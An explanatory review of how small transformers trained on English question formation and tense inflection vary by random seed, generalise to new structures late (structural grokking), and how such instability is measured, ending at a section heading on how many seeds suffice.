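# Seed-dependent instability and delayed out-of-distribution generalisation in small transformers, and their relation to grokking

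## What do these experiments train, and what do they test?

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained the same small transformer 50 times on the same mixture of sentences, changing only the random seed. All 50 runs learned to turn English statements into questions with 100% accuracy when the statements resembled those in the training questions. On statements with a structure that the training questions lacked, some runs ended near 100%, others ended near 0%, and others still swung between high and low scores. The peer-reviewed version of the study is Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2025), *Data Drives Unstable Hierarchical Generalization in LMs*, published at EMNLP.

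The usual check on a trained network, its accuracy on fresh examples of the familiar kind, could not have told these runs apart.

### The network and its training

A transformer language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which in these experiments are whole words and punctuation marks from a vocabulary of 72. At each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Each token starts as a vector, or list of numbers, which is updated by each layer in turn. In each layer, self-attention computes a weighted average of token vectors for every token, with weights that depend on what the tokens are. Further arithmetic turns this average into the token's new vector. In a decoder-only transformer, the average includes only the token itself and the tokens before it, so the same network can process a statement and then continue it, word by word, with the matching question.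 Qin and colleagues use vectors of 512 numbers, with six layers for the question task and four for a second task on verb tense.

Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that fix all this arithmetic, so as to lower a quantity known as the training loss. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, write it out for one example. The statement "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait", its full stop, a marker that asks for a question, and the question itself make a sequence of 21 tokens, s₁ to s₂₁, and the loss on that sequence is

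$$-\log p(s) = -\sum_{i=2}^{21} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}).$$

Each term in the loss is zero if the network gave probability 1 to the token that came next, and grows as that probability falls. The sum includes the tokens in the statement as well as those in the question. The animal in a statement can't be predicted, so the loss can be well above zero even when the network does the task perfectly. The loss has converged when its curve flattens.

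Each run lasts 300,000 steps, and each step changes the weights slightly using a few examples. Ahuja and colleagues use eight examples per step, so the network goes through its 100,000 training examples 24 times. Qin and colleagues save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every 2,000 steps and test it, so each run yields a curve of about 150 points rather than a single final score.

This procedure has two random elements, the starting weights and the order of the training examples, and the computer generates both from a number called the random seed. Before the work on transformers, large variation between seeds had already been found in recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020), one type of recurrent network scored anywhere from 17% to 90% on a test of new structures, depending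 on the seed. In the same researchers' earlier paper, *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (2018), most networks of another type scored low on such a test, but one came close to a perfect score.

### Training data that fit two rules

Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with a learner who sees a blue triangle and hears it called a "blick", which could mean "triangle" or "blue object". Only an object that fits one meaning but not the other, such as a red triangle, would show which meaning the learner had adopted.

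In both language tasks, a rule about word order and a rule about grammatical structure give the same correct answer on every training example of the task. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the network's accuracy on unseen examples of this same kind. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is its accuracy on examples where the two rules disagree, and whose structure the researchers deliberately kept out of the task's training examples. The standard OOD set has 10,000 sentences.

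The design goes back to an argument by the linguist Noam Chomsky. He held that children hardly ever hear sentences that distinguish the two rules, yet all of them learn the structural one, and he concluded that people have an inborn bias towards it. Some linguists dispute that such sentences are so rare. The dispute matters less for the network experiments, because researchers control the training data and can leave those sentences out.

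In question formation, the network must turn a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb (here *do*, *does*, *don't* or *doesn't*) to the front. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, and finding it requires the sentence's syntax tree, which is how its words group into phrases and those phrases into larger ones.

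In the training sentence "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the first auxiliary is *does*. It is also the main auxiliary, because the main clause is "my unicorn does move the dogs" and "that do wait" only describes the dogs. Under either rule, the question is therefore "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?"

The two rules produce different questions from the test sentence "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The linear rule moves the first auxiliary, *doesn't*, which belongs to the clause describing the unicorn, and this gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The hierarchical rule treats "my unicorn who doesn't sing" as one unit, the subject, and moves the auxiliary that follows it, which gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

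The two statements differ in where the modifying clause appears. The sentence about the dogs is right-branching, meaning the modifying clause comes at the end and doesn't interrupt the main clause. The sentence about the unicorn that doesn't sing has a centre embedding, meaning the modifying clause comes between the main clause's subject and its verb.

The second task, tense inflection, is to convert a past-tense sentence to the present tense. English past-tense verbs have the same form for singular and plural, so the network has to use a noun to determine whether *smiled* becomes *smiles* or *smile*. Under the linear rule the verb agrees with the most recent noun, and under the hierarchical rule it agrees with its subject. For "My zebra behind the peacock smiled", both rules give *smiles* because both nouns are singular. For "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the linear rule gives "My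 zebra behind the peacocks smile" because *peacocks* is plural, while the hierarchical rule gives "My zebra behind the peacocks smiles" because the subject, *zebra*, is singular.

The phrase "behind the peacocks" has no verb, so it is not a clause. Qin and colleagues class sentences with such a phrase as right-branching, even though the phrase stands between the subject and the verb. "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here" is a centre-embedded counterpart. In this task, sentences of both kinds can be ambiguous if the two nouns agree in number.

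Researchers still use this design, now with natural text as well as invented sentences. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) used a grammatical parser to remove sentences that favour the hierarchical rule for verb agreement from Wikipedia text. They then tested language models on pairs such as "Dogs on the donkey play" and "Dogs on the donkey plays". A model trained only on the filtered English text picked the correct version in 56% of artificial test pairs, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

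### The copying task

Only half of the 100,000 training examples in the question data are questions. In the other half, the network receives a statement ending in a different marker and must repeat the statement unchanged.

McCoy and colleagues explained in 2018 why the training data includes copying. The question half can't include statements with a centre embedding, because their correct questions would show which rule is right. But a network that had never seen such statements could reasonably learn that subjects don't take relative clauses, and its failure on the OOD test would then not show which rule it was inclined to learn. Copying avoids this problem because a statement such as "the newts who don't fly do see my yak" can appear with itself as the answer. No auxiliary moves, so the example gives no direct evidence about which one should move in a question.

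The copied statements, however, do contain hints that English has hierarchical structure. McCoy and colleagues point out that in a sentence like "my walrus by the yaks does read" the auxiliary agrees with its subject, the walrus, and not with the nearer yaks. A decoder-only transformer's loss covers every word of every statement, so correctly predicting that *does* lowers the loss. "Ambiguous" therefore describes only the question task, not the whole training set. Qin and colleagues keep the questions fixed and change the mix of copied statements, which strongly affects the rule that runs end up following.

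Tense inflection does not need a copying task, because its centre-embedded sentences can be ambiguous. The original data included a copying task, but the OOD results stayed the same when Qin and colleagues removed it.

### Reading the OOD score

For question formation, the researchers score only the first word of the output. McCoy and colleagues chose this measure because their networks rarely produced the full correct question under either rule. The outputs broke off early or contained a similar word in place of the right one. The two rules give different first words when the statement's two auxiliaries differ, as they do in every test statement. The test set also leaves out statements with one singular and one plural auxiliary, where a network could find the right one by matching it to the subject. For tense inflection, the score is the share of sentences in which the main verb has the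 right form.

A network that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% on both tests. One that always follows the linear rule scores 100% on the ID test but 0% on the OOD test. A network that picks at random among the four auxiliaries will be right about 25% of the time, so one that scores 0% must consistently avoid the correct auxiliary. It could in theory do so by producing auxiliaries that are not in the statement, but McCoy and colleagues checked their recurrent networks and found that, for most of them, more than 98% of first words were one of the statement's two auxiliaries.

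Scores between the extremes are harder to interpret, and mean little without the individual runs and their training curves. A score near 25% may be guesswork, and one near 50% may come from a network that picks at random between the two auxiliaries in the input. An intermediate score may also come from a network that applies the hierarchical rule only to some structures. When Qin and colleagues restricted the copied statements to a single syntactic structure, the trained networks moved the right auxiliary in test sentences with that structure or similar ones, but fell to 25% on very different ones. Ahuja and colleagues took a checkpoint with an OOD score of 30%, close to guessing, and switched off some of its attention heads (the parallel units that carry out self-attention) to obtain one network that scored 100% and another that scored 0%. An average over several seeds may also describe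 none of them. Ahuja and colleagues' average of roughly 76% on question formation came from five seeds, at least one of which had reached 100%.

A perfect score covers only one word of each question, and the rest may be wrong. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, also scored whole questions. They give 0% as the typical figure in earlier work and report an average of 32% for one of their own networks, which had an added memory suited to nested structure. The score also doesn't show how a network finds the auxiliary it moves. A network following the rule "move the last auxiliary" would also pick *does* in the sentence about the unicorn that doesn't sing. That shortcut fails on the training sentence about the dogs that do wait, and McCoy and colleagues varied the sentence types so that no simple rule of position would find the main auxiliary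 every time. More elaborate shortcuts remain conceivable, so the safest reading of 100% is that the network's choices match the hierarchical rule on the sentence types in the test.

### Grokking

In classic grokking, accuracy on unseen examples of the training task rises well after the network has fitted the examples it trains on. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer on half of all the equations for division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic that wraps around at 97. Accuracy on that half was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half took nearly a million steps to reach that level.

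Power and colleagues also found that weight decay, a training penalty that steadily shrinks the weights, more than halved the amount of data their networks needed, compared with most other changes they tried. (Weight decay is different from the gradual reduction of the step size, or learning rate, that Qin and colleagues use.) But Power and colleagues left weight decay out of the division run to show how late the rise can come, so grokking can occur without it.

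The unseen equations in that experiment are a random half of the same table, so they are an ID test in the sense used here. On question formation and tense inflection, ID accuracy reaches its ceiling early, and in some runs OOD accuracy rises late. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) named this structural grokking in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*.

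## What happens to the held-out test after the training loss has converged?

Until 2023, published work had found that transformers trained from scratch learn the linear rule and keep to it. Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, trained three-layer transformers on question formation, tense inflection and two other tasks of the same design, with ten seeds each. On question formation, the transformers got every word right for an average of at least 95% of familiar sentences. Their median first-word accuracy on the OOD test was 0.03%, and it hardly varied between seeds. One type of recurrent network had a median of 32.9% on the same test, so the transformers were even more biased towards the linear rule.

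Another task required the network to negate sentences such as "the bird will sing because the cat will swim" by inserting "not". The main clause came first in every training example of this task. When the "because" clause came first, as in "because the cat will swim the bird will sing", the networks nearly always negated "swim" instead of the main verb, "sing".

Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) found much the same in *Coloring the Blank Slate*. Their one-layer transformers moved the correct auxiliary in 7% of English test sentences, averaged over ten runs, and followed the linear rule in nearly all the others. T5, a 12-layer transformer pre-trained on a large body of web text, moved the correct auxiliary in 87%. Mueller and colleagues concluded that the preference for the hierarchical rule comes from such pre-training and not from the architecture.

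### Stopping at peak ID accuracy

Petty and Frank allowed each run up to 100 passes through the training data, but they used early stopping, which ends a run once accuracy on unseen in-distribution (ID) examples stops improving. Early stopping is common because it saves computing time and because further training can make a network worse on unseen examples. The stopping rule depends only on ID accuracy, so if that accuracy levels off while the network still follows the linear rule, the run ends and the linear rule is the published result.

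Murty and colleagues kept training their models after the training loss had converged. They used decoder-only transformers with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, with ten seeds per depth. Runs lasted 300,000 steps on question formation and tense inflection, and 400,000 on a third task with brackets.

In the bracket task, the network predicts the next symbol in strings of correctly nested brackets such as "([])", with 20 kinds of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. Murty and colleagues define a string's structure as its pattern of opening and closing brackets, regardless of kind, so "([])" and "{()}" have the same structure. The training set had 200,000 strings, and the OOD test used only structures that were not in the training set. The score is how often the network ranks the correct closing bracket above the other 19, counting only cases where the matching opening bracket is at least ten symbols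 back.

On all three tasks, average OOD accuracy at the best depth kept rising long after ID accuracy had levelled off. On question formation, the average over ten seeds was under 40% when early stopping would have ended the run, and under 90% at the end. On tense inflection, it rose from under 50% to under 80%. These bounds are loose, but Murty and colleagues also write that the mean reaches 80% and that several seeds come close to 100%.

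A simple explanation would be that the training loss was still falling all this time. Murty and colleagues checked this on question formation and found that the average loss was flat from about step 10,000 at every depth. All depths also ended with a similar loss, whether or not they generalised. By then the network has seen only 80,000 examples, so the loss levels off before one full pass through the training data. Most of the OOD improvement comes in the 290,000 steps after that. (A curve that looks flat can still hide small changes, especially when most of the loss comes from words that nobody could predict.)

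However, early stopping doesn't explain all of the earlier failures. Mueller and colleagues also trained 12-layer networks such as T5 on the tasks from random weights, for up to 500 epochs. They report the highest OOD accuracy reached at any point in training, so early stopping could not have hidden it. On English question formation, that accuracy was between 40% and 50%, no better than choosing randomly between a sentence's two auxiliaries.

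Murty and colleagues attribute this result to depth, since 12 layers may be too many. Ahuja and colleagues instead point to differences in architecture and loss. The two earlier studies used encoder-decoder transformers, in which one stack of layers processes the statement and another produces the question, and computed the loss only on the question. Murty and colleagues used decoder-only networks and computed the loss on the statement too. When Ahuja and colleagues trained both kinds for 300,000 steps with five seeds, some of the decoder-only runs reached 100% on the OOD test for question formation, but none of the encoder-decoder runs did. The encoder-decoder networks still did worse when Ahuja and colleagues varied their depth (from 2 to 16 layers), number of attention heads or vector size.

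Murty and colleagues' claim that the improvement came "simply by training for longer" is therefore too strong. Longer training leads networks that learn to predict every word of the sequence to adopt the hierarchical rule, but it would probably have made little difference on question formation in the encoder-decoder networks of the earlier studies.

### Depth and structural grokking

For each depth, Murty and colleagues count how many of the ten seeds exceed 80% OOD accuracy at some point in training. On both language tasks, the share of successful seeds forms an inverted U as depth increases, with most seeds succeeding at an intermediate depth and few or none in very shallow or very deep networks. Ahuja and colleagues took their depths for the two tasks from this work, as did Qin and colleagues.

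With only ten seeds per depth, the exact position of the peak is uncertain. If the true chance of success is one in two, ten seeds will give between three and seven successes about nine times in ten. The evidence that networks at the extremes of depth rarely succeed is stronger. The best depth also seems to depend on how the network is trained. Ahuja and colleagues' decoder-only networks, trained with the loss restricted to the question, did best with 12 layers, where three of five seeds reached 100%.

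Murty and colleagues then looked for an internal property of the networks that would identify the best-generalising depth. They measured three candidate properties every 3,000 steps.

The first candidate was the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, here divided by the number of layers. It was a natural choice because weight decay, which keeps weights small, helps classic grokking. The second was attention sparsity, or how much each token's weighted average depends on only a few other tokens. Earlier theoretical work had linked growing weights to sparser attention, and sparser attention to linguistic structure.

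Both quantities grew during training at every depth, in networks that generalised and in networks that didn't. The shallowest networks ended with the largest norms and the sparsest attention, yet they never generalised. (The paper's introduction has the order reversed, with both quantities increasing with depth, but on neither account do they peak in the middle.)

The third candidate, tree-structuredness, measures how closely the network's computation resembles building up a sentence phrase by phrase. Take the phrase "my unicorn". The network computes one vector for it inside a sentence and another when the phrase stands alone. If the network treats the phrase as a unit, the surrounding words should make little difference and the two vectors should be similar. For a sentence $S$ and a tree $T$ that divides it into phrases, Murty and colleagues add up the differences:

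$$\mathrm{SCI}(S,T) = \sum_{p \in T} d\left(v_p^S, \tilde{v}_p\right).$$

Here $v_p^S$ is the vector for phrase $p$ within the sentence, $\tilde{v}_p$ is its vector without the context, and $d$ is a distance based on the angle between them. SCI stands for span contextual invariance, although a low value is what indicates that context matters little. A search then finds the tree $\hat{T}(S)$ that fits the network's computation best, and the tree score compares it with the average tree over a set of sentences $\mathcal{D}$:

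$$t_{\text{score}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{S \in \mathcal{D}} \left( \mathbb{E}_T\,\mathrm{SCI}(S,T) - \mathrm{SCI}(S,\hat{T}(S)) \right).$$

If the distances add up to 2.0 for the average tree and 0.5 for the best one, the sentence contributes 1.5. A network scores zero when every way of dividing the sentence works equally well, even if all the distances are small.

The score can be calculated from training sentences alone, and Murty and colleagues used 10,000 of them. The score rose over time at all depths, and on both language tasks it was highest at the depth that generalised best. Less expectedly, the best-fitting trees moved closer to the correct syntax trees in all the networks, including those that never passed the OOD test. So the failing networks had also learned a good deal of sentence structure, but their computation followed it less closely.

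This evidence is suggestive but comes from few cases. It compares three depths per task: the shallowest, the best, and the deepest with at least one successful run. A measure unrelated to generalisation would peak at the best depth a third of the time by chance. The result also concerns differences between depths, so it doesn't explain why two seeds at the same depth learn different rules.

### The course of single runs

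In an appendix, Qin and colleagues follow individual runs at the same depth on the original question-formation data. They report 30 runs in the text but 50 seeds in the figure caption.

Until the training loss converges, the loss, ID accuracy and OOD accuracy follow a similar course in all runs. Once the loss has converged, every run reaches 0% on the OOD test, the score of a network that follows the linear rule. At this stage, Petty and Frank's conclusion would be right for every seed.

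OOD accuracy then starts to rise, and the rise can begin quite early, at least in Ahuja and colleagues' networks. They report 5% at around step 9,000 and 30% for a checkpoint at step 15,000. This may be why Murty and colleagues' average OOD accuracy at the early-stopping point could be above zero. In their runs, the training loss generally levelled off before ID accuracy did, so some runs may already have begun to move away from the linear rule by the time ID accuracy peaked.

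After the training loss has converged, OOD accuracy diverges between seeds. In some runs it rises to 100% and stays there, but in many it climbs, drops sharply and climbs again, while the loss and ID accuracy stay where they were. Qin and colleagues measure the size of these swings with total variation, the average change from one checkpoint to the next.

For some seeds, OOD accuracy remains unstable throughout training, even though Qin and colleagues steadily lower the learning rate. A high learning rate could carry the weights back and forth between two solutions, but if that were the whole cause, the swings should die down as the rate falls. The final score of an unstable run depends partly on when training stops.

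### What an average over seeds can hide

Murty and colleagues describe the improvement on new structures as gradual, and their curves are averages over ten seeds. An average can rise gradually even if no single run does. The table gives an invented example with five runs, each tested at five checkpoints.

| OOD accuracy at step | 20,000 | 80,000 | 140,000 | 200,000 | 260,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
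| Run A | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Run B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Run C | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Run D | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Run E | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| **Average** | **0%** | **20%** | **40%** | **60%** | **80%** |

The average goes up by 20 points each time, yet no run ever scores 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. Run C falls back to 0% at the last checkpoint, but the average still rises because runs D and E jump at the same time. Counting the seeds that pass 80% at some point can also overstate success, since all five runs would count although only four end above 80%.

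Real runs are less tidy than this, and some spend time at intermediate scores. Murty and colleagues' curves are good evidence of a late rise, but judging how fast and steady it is requires looking at individual runs.

### Later evidence on the delay

Ahuja and colleagues, in a 2025 journal article, came closest to independently repeating Murty and colleagues' experiment. They trained decoder-only networks on the two original English tasks, and also on German question formation, turning active sentences into passive ones, and a simplified verb-agreement task. On all five tasks, ID accuracy typically reached 100% long before OOD accuracy became high. On each task, at least one of the five seeds reached 100% on the OOD test, and others ended lower. The delay and the differences between seeds therefore don't depend on one research group's code or on the two original datasets.

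DuSell and Cotterell offer a partial counterexample. They trained five-layer transformers with about 200,000 weights, compared with 18 million in Ahuja and colleagues' six-layer networks, and stopped at convergence. They scored the probability that the network gives to each answer, whereas the other studies take only its most likely output. On question formation, their standard transformer already favoured the main clause's auxiliary as the first word, but it favoured the linear rule when they scored whole questions. The set-ups differ in so many ways that it's unclear what removed the phase at 0%, but evidently not every small transformer goes through it.

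A related delay occurs in ordinary language-model training. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on web text for 2,000 steps and tested them every 100 steps. Each test item was a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and the network was correct if it gave the grammatical one the higher probability. For each pair, they identified the shortest phrase that contains the error and the context needed to spot it. They split the pairs by whether that phrase, in its grammatical or ungrammatical form, had appeared word for word in the training text. Accuracy reached 80% later on the pairs whose phrases had not appeared than on those whose phrases had.

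Muckatira and colleagues compared the lag with the lags from 1,000 random splits of the same sizes to check that it was not a chance result of the split. Five of six grammatical phenomena passed this check in at least two of three seeds, and the sixth showed no lag. The paper's main analysis covers only the five that passed, so its claim that the lag occurs in all the phenomena it analyses is partly a result of this selection.

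This delay also differs from the one in the small transformers. The 2,000 steps cover only the beginning of pre-training, well short of the long plateau on which Murty and colleagues' result depends. The unfamiliar pairs contain new phrases but not necessarily new structures, and the training data may have included many other sentences that follow the relevant grammatical rule.

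## How is instability measured, within a run and between runs?

OOD accuracy can vary widely during a single run and between finished runs, and neither kind of variation implies the other. If half of the seeds go to 0% early and stay there while the other half go to 100% and stay there, no run is unstable, yet the final scores differ as much as possible. If every run keeps moving between 40% and 60%, all of them are unstable but they end with similar scores.

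### Total variation within one run

Qin and colleagues calculate a run's total variation (TV), its average change between checkpoints, as

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \left| \mathrm{Acc}_t - \mathrm{Acc}_{t-1} \right|.$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}_t$ is the OOD accuracy at checkpoint $t$, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and $|T|$ is the number of checkpoints. A run of 300,000 steps with a checkpoint every 2,000 steps has about 150 checkpoints. Because the formula takes the absolute value of each change, a fall adds to the total instead of cancelling an earlier rise. The table gives TV for four invented runs.

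| OOD accuracy during the run | Sum of the changes | TV |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at one value throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Rises once from 0% to 100% | 1 | 0.007 |
| Rises to 100% and falls back to 0%, ten times | 20 | 0.13 |
| Alternates between 20% and 80% at every checkpoint | 90 | 0.6 |

The single rise gives 0.007 whether it takes one checkpoint or a hundred, because the steps of a climb from 0 to 1 without any drops always add up to 1. TV therefore measures back-and-forth movement, not how sudden a change is. A late, abrupt and permanent jump, the usual picture of grokking, adds almost nothing to it.

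TV also depends on how often the researchers save checkpoints. Saving one every 4,000 steps would halve the number of changes in the average. In a run whose accuracy changes slowly, the sum of the changes would stay the same, so TV would double, to 0.013 for the single rise. The run that alternates at every checkpoint would show the same accuracy each time, and its TV would drop from 0.6 to 0. Run length also affects TV. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, train question-formation networks for 600,000 steps, and a single rise in a run that long would give half the TV. TV values are only comparable between runs with the same length and checkpoint spacing.

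An average of this kind also doesn't show the size and timing of individual changes. Ten jumps of 1.0 and a hundred jumps of 0.1 both total 10 and give a TV of 0.07, although the first run keeps switching between the two rules and the second may never follow either. A run that swings for 100,000 steps and then settles can have the same TV as one that is steady for 200,000 steps and then starts to swing. Reporting the largest single change and calculating TV separately for the last part of training would distinguish these cases.

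A low TV doesn't show that a run has learned a rule. Runs whose accuracy stays at 25% and runs whose accuracy stays at 100% both have a TV of 0, and Qin and colleagues find steady runs that follow neither rule when the training sentences have too little variety. They therefore plot each run's TV against its final accuracy.

That plot needs some care, because accuracy can't go above 100% or below 0%. Suppose a network gives the correct auxiliary a probability of 99% at one checkpoint and 80% at the next. It still picks the right word every time, so its accuracy doesn't change. A change of the same size around 50% could reverse every answer. Runs with accuracy near 0% or 100% therefore tend to look steadier than runs in the middle, even if the networks are changing just as much. This may contribute to the low variation at the extremes, but it can't explain swings from 0% to 100%.

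### Noise from a small test set

TV is also too high when the test set is small. In these experiments, an unchanged network always gets the same score, because the test sentences are fixed and its answer is always its most likely word. But the weights keep changing, so answers to borderline sentences flip in both directions. On a small test set these flips don't cancel exactly, and because TV adds up the absolute values of the differences, every leftover difference increases it.

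As an extreme case, imagine a network whose true accuracy is always $p$ but whose answers to the $n$ test sentences are independent from one checkpoint to the next. Its score will change between checkpoints by an average of about

$$\frac{2\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{\pi n}}.$$

At an accuracy of 50%, this is 0.056 with 100 test sentences and 0.0056 with 10,000. So even with the standard OOD set, guessing could produce nearly as much TV as a single rise from 0% to 100%. With 100 sentences, it could produce nearly half the TV of ten full swings. Small differences in TV between runs at intermediate accuracy may therefore mean little.

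Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, proves that a finite test set overstates, on average, how much the true accuracies of finished runs vary. Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the seed. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The best quarter of runs on one half did only 0.02% better than average on the other, so nearly all of their advantage was luck with particular images. Jordan estimates that the true variance between runs was about one-twentieth of the variance on the test set.

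Jordan found two exceptions, in which runs really do differ in quality. They occur when training is unstable and when the test data is of a different kind from the training data. Both apply to the grammar experiments. With 10,000 test sentences, sampling could explain a gap between 70% and 71%, but not one between 0% and 100%. Jordan's split is an easy way to check gaps of intermediate size. If the seeds that do well on one half of the OOD sentences also do well on the other, the difference between seeds is real.

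When a model's answers involve chance, researchers also need to test the same model twice. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) gives an example from reinforcement learning, where a language model's sampled answers determine which training problems get a given difficulty label. The sets of problems with that label had an overlap of 0.751 between two separately trained seeds (1 would mean identical sets) and 0.798 when one model was sampled twice. Resampling one model therefore reproduced about 81% of the apparent disagreement between seeds.

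### Total variation distance

Statisticians use a similar name, total variation distance, for the difference between two probability distributions:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

Suppose 70% of runs on one training set follow the hierarchical rule and 30% the linear rule, while on another training set the split is 40% and 60%. The distance between the two sets of outcomes is 0.3. This distance compares populations of runs and does not depend on order in time. Qin and colleagues' TV describes the path of a single run, and two runs with the same TV can follow entirely different rules.

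### Sorting finished runs

To measure differences between runs, Qin and colleagues use the rule commitment ratio, which is the share of runs that end with an OOD accuracy above 95% or below 5%. If 30 of 50 runs end above 95% and 10 end below 5%, the ratio is 40 out of 50, or 80%.

The ratio counts runs that follow the hierarchical rule together with runs that follow the linear rule. It is 100% if all runs follow the same rule or if they split evenly between the two, so the share for each rule should also be reported. The ratio also uses only the end of each run. A run that swings between 0% and 100% may happen to stop at a peak and count as committed, so TV should be reported alongside the ratio.

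Other studies ask for perfect agreement with a rule. Wilson and Frank (2023), in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, trained 100 seeds of each type of network and counted the seeds for which every test answer fitted a given rule. They point out that perfect agreement is easier to achieve on a small test set. In an earlier study by Kharitonov and Chaabouni, the test set was whatever the training set left out, so it shrank from 16 examples to 4 as the training set grew. A network that follows a rule 90% of the time has about a 66% chance of appearing perfect on 4 independent examples, but a 19% chance on 16. A larger training set could therefore seem to make networks more consistent merely because the test set was smaller. Wilson and Frank avoided this problem by using the same test examples throughout. The 95% cut-off on 10,000 sentences avoids it too.

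A high commitment ratio can also come from a third rule, like the "move the last auxiliary" shortcut in question formation. Wilson and Frank show this on a task where the network reads a string such as "aaaabaaaa" and must output "b". That answer fits a hierarchical rule (output the middle symbol), a linear rule (output the fifth symbol) and a counting rule (output the rarest symbol). In Kharitonov and Chaabouni's test strings, the middle symbol was never the more common one, so a network that counted symbols would have seemed to follow the hierarchical rule. Wilson and Frank added strings such as "abaaa", where the counting rule gives "b" and the other two give "a". Of their 100 transformers, 79 followed the counting rule on every test string, and none followed the hierarchical rule on every string.

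### Averages of two clusters

For many experiments, a mean and a standard deviation describe the runs well. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 500 seeds. The final accuracies formed a single narrow peak around 90.5% to 91%, so the mean is close to what a new run will score.

When the results are bimodal, the mean may describe none of the runs, and adding the standard deviation doesn't reveal the two groups. If eight of ten runs end at 100% and two at 0%, the mean is 80% and the standard deviation is about 40 percentage points, which looks like a wide spread around a typical score of 80%. Ten networks that each get 80% of sentences right would have the same mean. Runs can cluster at intermediate scores, as Zhao and colleagues' three-layer networks do at around 70% on question formation.

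In the first case, training usually produces the hierarchical rule but sometimes fails completely, while in the second it never produces the rule. Zhao and colleagues distinguish the two by reporting the share of runs that succeed and the average score of those runs. Readers can then tell whether a rise in the overall mean comes from more runs succeeding or from successful runs scoring higher.

Medians can hide even more. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports the median OOD accuracy of five seeds in its main results. An appendix shows all five, and in the two settings that generalise best, one or two seeds do much worse than the rest on all three OOD test sets. The median does not reflect these low scores because most seeds did well. In an appendix to their own paper, Qin and colleagues plot medians with error bars from the 35th to the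 65th percentile, which cover only the middle 30% of runs. If 35 of 50 runs were at 100% and 15 at 0%, the error bar would have zero length. Plotting one dot per seed avoids this problem.

### Testing for two clusters

With few runs, or with many at intermediate scores, it can be hard to tell by eye whether there are two clusters. Hartigan's dip test puts a number on it. For each possible score, one calculates the share of runs at or below that score, which gives a curve $F_n$ that climbs from 0 to 1. The test then finds the single-peaked distribution whose own curve $G$ comes closest, and the dip is the largest gap that remains:

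$$D = \min_{G\ \text{single-peaked}}\ \max_x |F_n(x)-G(x)|.$$

The dip reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half of the runs are at one value and half are at another. If the split is 80% to 20%, the dip is 0.1. The p-value is the chance of getting a dip at least as large as the observed one when the runs come from a single-peaked distribution, usually a uniform one. A dip of 0.1 would be strong evidence against a single peak with 50 runs but unremarkable with ten, so the test can easily miss a cluster of two runs out of ten.

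A significant dip test rules out a single peak, but it doesn't show that there are exactly two clusters or that they lie at 0% and 100%. The result also depends on which runs are included. Qin and colleagues note that their final accuracies are clearly clustered only when they exclude unstable runs. Clustering among the remaining runs is informative because the definition of TV allows a steady run to stay at 60%, but readers need to know the cut-off for exclusion and how many runs it removed.

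Accuracy can also make networks look clustered when they aren't. Suppose some networks give the correct auxiliary a probability of 51% in every test sentence and the wrong one 49%, while others do the reverse. The probabilities hardly differ between the two groups, but one group scores 100% and the other 0%. Their losses on the auxiliary, $-\log p$ where $p$ is the probability of the correct one, are close, at 0.67 and 0.71. If the two groups instead gave the correct auxiliary 99.9% and 0.1%, their accuracies would be the same, but their losses would be 0.001 and 6.9. So if the clusters remain when loss replaces accuracy, the cut-off between right and wrong answers did not create them.

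Zhao and colleagues use this check in response to the argument that sudden improvements in language models come from all-or-nothing scoring. Some of their tasks require long answers in which every token must be right, so one bad token spoils the whole answer. As a continuous counterpart, they take the largest loss on any token in each answer and average it over the test set $X$:

$$\mathrm{error}(f,X)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max_i L\big(f(x_{0\ldots i-1}),x_i\big).$$

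$L$ is the loss that network $f$ incurs on token $x_i$ after reading the correct tokens before it. The dip test was also applied to loss, and it rejects a single-peaked distribution for question formation. But loss has no upper limit, so a few confidently wrong answers can dominate a run's average. It therefore works better as a check on accuracy than as a replacement for it.

### How many seeds are enough?

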